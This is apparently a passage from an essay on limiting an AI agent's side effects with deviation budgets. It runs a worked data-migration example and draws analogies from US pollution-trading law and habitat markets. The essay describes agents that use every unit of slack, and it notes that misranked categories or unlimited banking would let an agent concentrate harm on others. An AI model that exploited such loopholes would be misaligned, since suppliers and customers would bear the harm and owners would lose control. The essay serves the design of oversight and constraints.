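Saisubramanian and colleagues find the slack needed to avoid all side effects by solving the problem twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and taking the difference in task reward. In the migration, that gives 13 − 10 = 3 days. Their experiments used simulated agents that pushed a box around rugs or drove past pedestrians near puddles. When the agents could avoid side effects altogether, the slack they needed was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. Less slack usually led to more side effects.

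The agent uses all its slack if that reduces side effects at all, so it may delay the migration by three days to avoid one trivial message. More importantly, the slack limits only the loss to the task, not the harm, so if every plan that finishes on time involves 20 messages, the agent sends 20. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

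An owner who worries more about messages than delay can reverse the ranking. The agent would first find the fewest messages that any workable plan requires, and could then exceed that number by at most $\delta$ to do the task better. If the minimum is 1 and $\delta$ is 2, the cap is 3 messages, but the owner doesn't have to guess in advance how many the job needs.

### Separate caps and one-way transfers

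Separate caps are the next strictest rule, and US air law uses them. Tatel (2021) explains in the federal appeals court ruling *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a standard for each pollutant and judges separately whether an area meets it. An area with too much ozone fails the ozone standard, even if its levels of other pollutants are low.

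In the migration, caps at the planned amounts limit the worst harm to 160, compared with 400 in the free pool. But they also block the run with 55 file changes, 1,000 dollars of overspend and 2 messages, even though its harm would be only 105.

The owner can allow that run without raising the worst-case harm. Rank the categories by harm per unit of charge, and let allowance move only from a more harmful category to a less harmful one. The migration agent could then use spare message allowance for files or purchases, but never the reverse. Number the categories from most to least harmful per unit, treat equally harmful ones as a single category, and write $a_i$ for the budget units planned for category $i$. The rule is

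$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In the migration, messages may therefore use at most 20 units, and all three categories together may use at most 100. The worst case is still 4 messages and 80 units of everything else, for a total of 160. If harm is proportional to the amount of deviation, permitted transfers never make the worst case worse, because each one replaces a unit of allowance with one that can do no more harm.

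One-way transfers therefore permit everything that separate caps permit, and more, with the same worst case. The owner needs to know only how the categories rank by harm, not the exact exchange rates between them. But if the owner mistakenly ranks messages as the least harmful category, the agent can move all 100 units into them, and the worst harm is 400 again.

Nash, in *Trading Species*, describes a similar rule for building on wildlife habitat and cites New Jersey's Pinelands as an example. Landowners need credits to build and can buy them from other landowners. The scheme ranks subregions by their importance to the habitat and restricts trades between them by rank. To protect the habitat, building rights must move from more important land to less important land. Nash's text gives the opposite direction, probably by mistake, since that would move building onto the better habitat.

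### A ceiling on each category

One-way transfers never let the agent send a fifth message. To allow a few more without allowing 20, the owner can keep the pool and add a *ceiling* $u_i$ on each category:

$$\sum_i w_i d_i \le B \quad \text{and} \quad d_i \le u_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The ceilings are higher than the planned amounts, so the agent can reach some of them but not all. Suppose the owner sets a ceiling of 8 messages and lets only the pool limit the other two categories. In the worst case, the agent sends all 8 messages, which use 40 units and cause harm of 160, and uses the other 60 units on files and purchases, which cause harm of 60. The total harm is 220.

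A ceiling also limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If a message did 50 points of harm instead of the estimated 20, the worst case would be 1,000 points in the free pool (20 × 50), 460 with the ceiling (8 × 50 + 60), and 280 with separate caps (4 × 50 + 80).

The ceiling blocks a plan with 15 file changes, 500 dollars of overspend and 10 messages, although the plan uses only 70 units. If all ten messages were routine notices that customers wanted, the owner would lose a good plan. However, the owner can set the ceiling in natural units, such as a number of messages. Most people would probably find it easier to decide how many messages are too many than how many file changes one message is worth.

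### Trading ratios

A *trading ratio* allows any number of messages but requires giving up more than one unit elsewhere for each unit transferred into that category. US law uses such ratios when a company builds or expands a large source of pollution in an area with too much ozone. The company has to obtain cuts larger than its increase, either from other sources in the area or from its own existing ones. According to Tatel, the ratio rises from 1.1 tons of cuts per new ton in areas with the mildest problem to 1.5 in the worst areas. In a "moderate" area, where the ratio is 1.15, a company that adds 200 tons has to obtain cuts of 230 tons, so total emissions fall by 30 tons.

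For the migration, the owner could apply a ratio $r$ only to message allowance beyond the planned amount. With $m$ standing for messages, the rule is

$$\sum_i w_i d_i + (r-1)\max(0,\; w_m d_m - a_m) \le B.$$

Suppose $r$ is 2. The first four messages use 5 units each, 20 in all. Each further message uses 10 units, because the agent has to give up two units elsewhere for every unit it moves. The remaining 80 units allow 8 more messages, for a total of 12. The worst harm is 12 × 20 = 240.

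An agent that cares only about the task would send just four messages, doing harm of 160. A fifth message would bring a benefit of 8, but the 10 units it uses would bring 10 if the agent spent them on files. If each message brought a benefit of 12, the agent would send all twelve. The number of messages sent under the ratio therefore depends on how useful they are, while a ceiling of 8 applies regardless of their usefulness.

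If the agent can send fractions of a message, the worst harm for ratios between 1 and 4 is $80 + 320/r$. At a ratio of 4, the worst harm is 160, the same as with separate caps, because each extra message uses 20 units, equal to the harm it does. A ratio of 1.5, the highest in the ozone rules, would limit harm much less. Each extra message would use 7.5 units and bring a benefit of 8, so the agent would send ten more and spend the last 5 units on files. The total harm would be 285 and the total benefit 117. At a ratio of 2, the harm would be 160 and the benefit 112, so lowering the ratio to 1.5 adds 125 points of harm for 5 points of benefit.

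A ratio matters only if it applies to some uses of allowance and not others. Nash discusses a proposal that landowners give up two allowances for every unit of habitat they destroy, and points out that issuing half as many allowances would have the same effect. Similarly, counting everything double against the migration agent's budget of 100 would be the same as giving it a budget of 50.

The table compares the rules on three plans. Run A has 55 file changes, 1,000 dollars of overspend and 2 messages. Run B has 30 file changes, 3,000 dollars and 8 messages. Run C has 15 file changes, 500 dollars and 10 messages.

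| Rule | Highest task benefit | Worst harm | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages locked, 80 units for the rest | 80 | 80 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Separate caps | 112 | 160 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| One-way transfers | 112 | 160 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pool with a ceiling of 8 messages | 124 | 220 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Two for one beyond 4 messages | 112 | 240 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
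| Free pool | 160 | 400 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Runs B and C both do harm of 220, but the ceiling blocks C and the trading ratio blocks B. The ceiling suits an owner who fears many messages, while the ratio suits one who will accept them if the agent gives up enough of everything else. Using both rules gives a worst case of 200, because 8 messages then use 60 units and leave only 40. However, it also blocks both plans.

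### Like-for-like replacement

A *like-for-like* rule requires an agent or company that offsets new harm by removing existing harm to remove harm of the same kind. The 2021 appeals court ruling concerned such a rule. In 2018, EPA had issued a rule that let companies offset an increase in one of two ozone-forming pollutants, volatile organic compounds and nitrogen oxides, with a cut in the other.

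In EPA's example, a company adds 200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in a moderate area. The ratio of 1.15 raises the required cut to 230 tons. If one ton of nitrogen oxides affects ozone as much as 5 tons of organic compounds, the company can instead cut 230 × 5 = 1,150 tons of organic compounds.

The 1.15 is a safety margin that covers only a small error in the exchange rate of 5. The company cuts 1,150 / 200 = 5.75 tons of organic compounds for each new ton of nitrogen oxides, so if the true exchange rate were 6, the trade would make ozone worse.

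The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and several other organisations challenged the rule, and the court struck it down. Congress had required companies to offset emissions of organic compounds with cuts in "such air pollutant". EPA took this to mean ozone, but Tatel pointed out that the statute had last mentioned ozone 334 words before the phrase, and organic compounds only five words before it. No one emits ozone directly, so a rule about emissions could hardly refer to it. Congress had also allowed trades between the two pollutants in another provision, which suggested that it had left them out of this one on purpose. EPA's *New Source Review Regulations; Correction* (2021) removed the trading provisions that July.

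The court decided the case on the wording of the statute and didn't rule on the argument that EPA had no rational basis for the trades. The ruling is therefore an example of a strict like-for-like rule in force, but it isn't evidence that the trades would have done harm. EPA had required every exchange rate to be set so that a trade improved ozone at least as much as a like-for-like cut would have.

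A like-for-like rule protects people from harms that the exchange rate ignores. EPA's rate would have been based only on the effect on ozone. Some volatile organic compounds also cause cancer, so a company could have exposed its neighbours to more carcinogens by emitting more of these compounds, while cutting nitrogen oxides to keep ozone steady.

The cost of forbidding trades falls on companies that could have made the other cut more cheaply. In EPA's example, cutting organic compounds is cheaper whenever removing a ton of them costs less than a fifth as much as removing a ton of nitrogen oxides. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting the trades. Its case page, *Sierra Club v. EPA*, describes them as a way to improve air quality "while fostering economic expansion". Congress recognized that like-for-like cuts can be pointless, and made an exception for sources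 where EPA finds that the air is better off without cuts in nitrogen oxides.

In a deviation ledger, write $A_i$ for the new deviation in category $i$ and $R_i$ for the old deviation that the agent removes. The rule is

$$R_i \ge q_i A_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

with a ratio $q_i$ of at least 1. If the migration agent has used its whole file allowance and the ratio is 1.1, it has to restore 11 files before it may change 10 others. It can't withdraw a message that someone has read, so no repair earns it another message. This can block a useful repair. Suppose the agent has broken a supplier's connection by editing three files, and only the supplier can restore it. If the message allowance is gone, restoring files doesn't entitle the agent to send the one message that would fix the problem.

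Nash reports that David Sohn and Madeline Cohen proposed giving landowners fewer allowances for restoring habitat than they need to destroy the same amount. Destroying one unit would take two allowances. If restoring a unit also earned two, owners could destroy as much as they restored, and wildlife would gain nothing. If it earned only one, owners would have little reason to restore anything, because they would need two allowances to build on that land later. Sohn and Cohen suggest an amount in between, such as one and a half, which would let owners destroy three quarters of a unit for each unit they restored, for a net gain of a quarter.

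The equivalent in a ledger is a 75% refund for a verified repair. Editing and restoring a file would then use a quarter of a unit, so a budget of 100 units would allow just under 400 such cycles, compared with 100 without the refund.

### Limits on carrying allowance forward

An agent can also trade between periods by saving allowance now and using it later. Suppose the migration runs for five weeks with $b = 20$ fresh units each week. If $H_t$ is the headroom at the end of week $t$ and $\kappa$ is the most that the agent may carry forward, the next week's budget is

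$$B_{t+1} = b + \min(\kappa,\, H_t).$$

This limit matters when harm grows faster than the number of messages. Suppose again that $m$ messages in the same week do harm of $1.25m^2$.

| Most the agent may carry forward | Most harmful pattern of messages over five weeks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100 |
| 10 units | 2, 6, 2, 6, 4 | 120 |
| Everything | 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 | 500 |

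The agent sends 20 messages in every case, and only the timing differs. A limit of 10 units prevents most of the extra harm. But if an agent had sent nothing for four weeks, the limit would also stop it from notifying eight customers in the week the service moves. If unused allowance lapses, the agent also has a reason to send messages early, in case they turn out to be needed.

Many pollution schemes let companies bank unused permits for later years. Nash would let a company use a banked permit only if a model predicts that pollution will stay within the standard for that year. Similarly, the migration's owner could check how many messages each supplier would receive in a week before letting the agent use its savings. The agent could then use them to send eight notices to eight customers, but not eight messages to one supplier.

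### Transfers that need approval

Under the loosest rule, the agent may propose any transfer but needs approval before making it. Approval doesn't have to come from a person. Nash and Richard Revesz have proposed a *constrained* pollution market in which a website approves or refuses each trade. The regulator first chooses a set of locations and the highest acceptable pollution at each one. When a buyer and a seller submit a trade, the website works out the new pattern of emissions $x'$ and uses a model of how pollution spreads to predict the level $P_j(x')$ at every location $j$. It approves the trade if

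$$P_j(x') \le L_j \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $L_j$ is the limit at location $j$. If the trade would break any limit, the website refuses it and restores the earlier data.

The constrained market keeps everyone in one market and blocks only the trades that would break a local limit. An alternative is to divide the country into zones and allow trades only within each zone, but Nash objects that zones small enough to prevent local concentrations of pollution would have too few buyers and sellers. Nash proposes a similar constrained market for building on habitat, in which the website would block any trade predicted to push a species below a viable population.

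A ledger could likewise limit predicted effects instead of categories. Suppose that $m$ messages to one supplier do harm of $1.25m^2$, and that messages to different suppliers don't affect each other. Ten messages to one supplier do harm of 125, while two to each of five suppliers do harm of 25. A ceiling of 8 messages in total would block both plans, but a limit of 3 per supplier would block only the more harmful one.

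This needs a model that predicts harm well, and the model can be wrong because its data are wrong or its designers misunderstood them. Errors matter more when people can't undo a trade. Nash notes that a company can reduce its emissions next year, but that restoring habitat on a building site is usually very expensive. The order of trades matters too. If the migration agent has already sent a supplier three trivial messages, the website's counterpart in the ledger will block an urgent fourth.

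A designer can combine automatic approval with human review of unusual cases. EPA's 2018 rule let states choose exchange rates between the two pollutants without EPA's approval. But if a state used a rate that wasn't in its official clean-air plan, the public could comment on it before a company received its permit. An owner might similarly approve common transfers in advance and review only those at a new exchange rate.

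### Unused allowance and repeated requests

The main objection to all these rules is that they waste allowance and make the agent ask for permission constantly. The arithmetic supports this, at least for separate caps. Suppose a job has ten categories whose needs vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 3. If every category has a cap of 12.5 units, about 80% of runs stay within any given cap, but only about 11% stay within all ten, so the agent would have to stop and ask in nearly nine runs out of ten.

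A single pool with the same total of 125 units would run out in only about 0.4% of runs, because high needs in some categories usually coincide with low needs in others. The difference would be smaller if the needs rose and fell together.

A pool with generous ceilings keeps most of this advantage. If no category may use more than 20 of the 125 units, the agent has to ask in under 1% of runs, but it can no longer put all 125 units into one undercharged category. The 1% figure assumes that the agent uses only what the job needs. An agent that uses as many units as it can would reach the ceilings more often, and the owner needs the ceilings most with that kind of agent.

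The objection also compares the rules at the same nominal budget, but an owner can set a larger budget if the restrictions make it safer. As the migration figures showed, a pool with the same worst-case harm as separate caps has to be so small that the agent achieves less with it than with the caps, even if part of the caps goes unused.

An agent can also make fewer requests without being given more freedom. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) describes an agent that tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Such a proof is useful because the owner then knows that the task or the rules have to change. Grouping the requests into a revised plan may also help. Claude Code users rejected a much larger share of plans than of single actions, which suggests, but doesn't prove,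 that people review plans more carefully.

Sometimes the owner can change the environment so that the agent doesn't need to ask. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*, and mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses because glare interfered with its robots. Before the migration starts, the owner could send every supplier one notice with the dates and a contact address, so that the agent has fewer reasons to write to them.

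Past approvals can also teach an agent what its owner objects to. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' simulations, agents caused far fewer side effects after a person had approved or rejected 500 randomly chosen actions. However, a yes or no doesn't distinguish mild from severe harm, and people may find it hard to judge an action without seeing the rest of the plan. The method also fails if the agent can't observe what the owner cares about. For example, a simulated box-pushing agent learned little when its description of the world left out whether the floor had a rug. A single migration won't produce 500 approvals, so this approach suits a company that runs many similar jobs.
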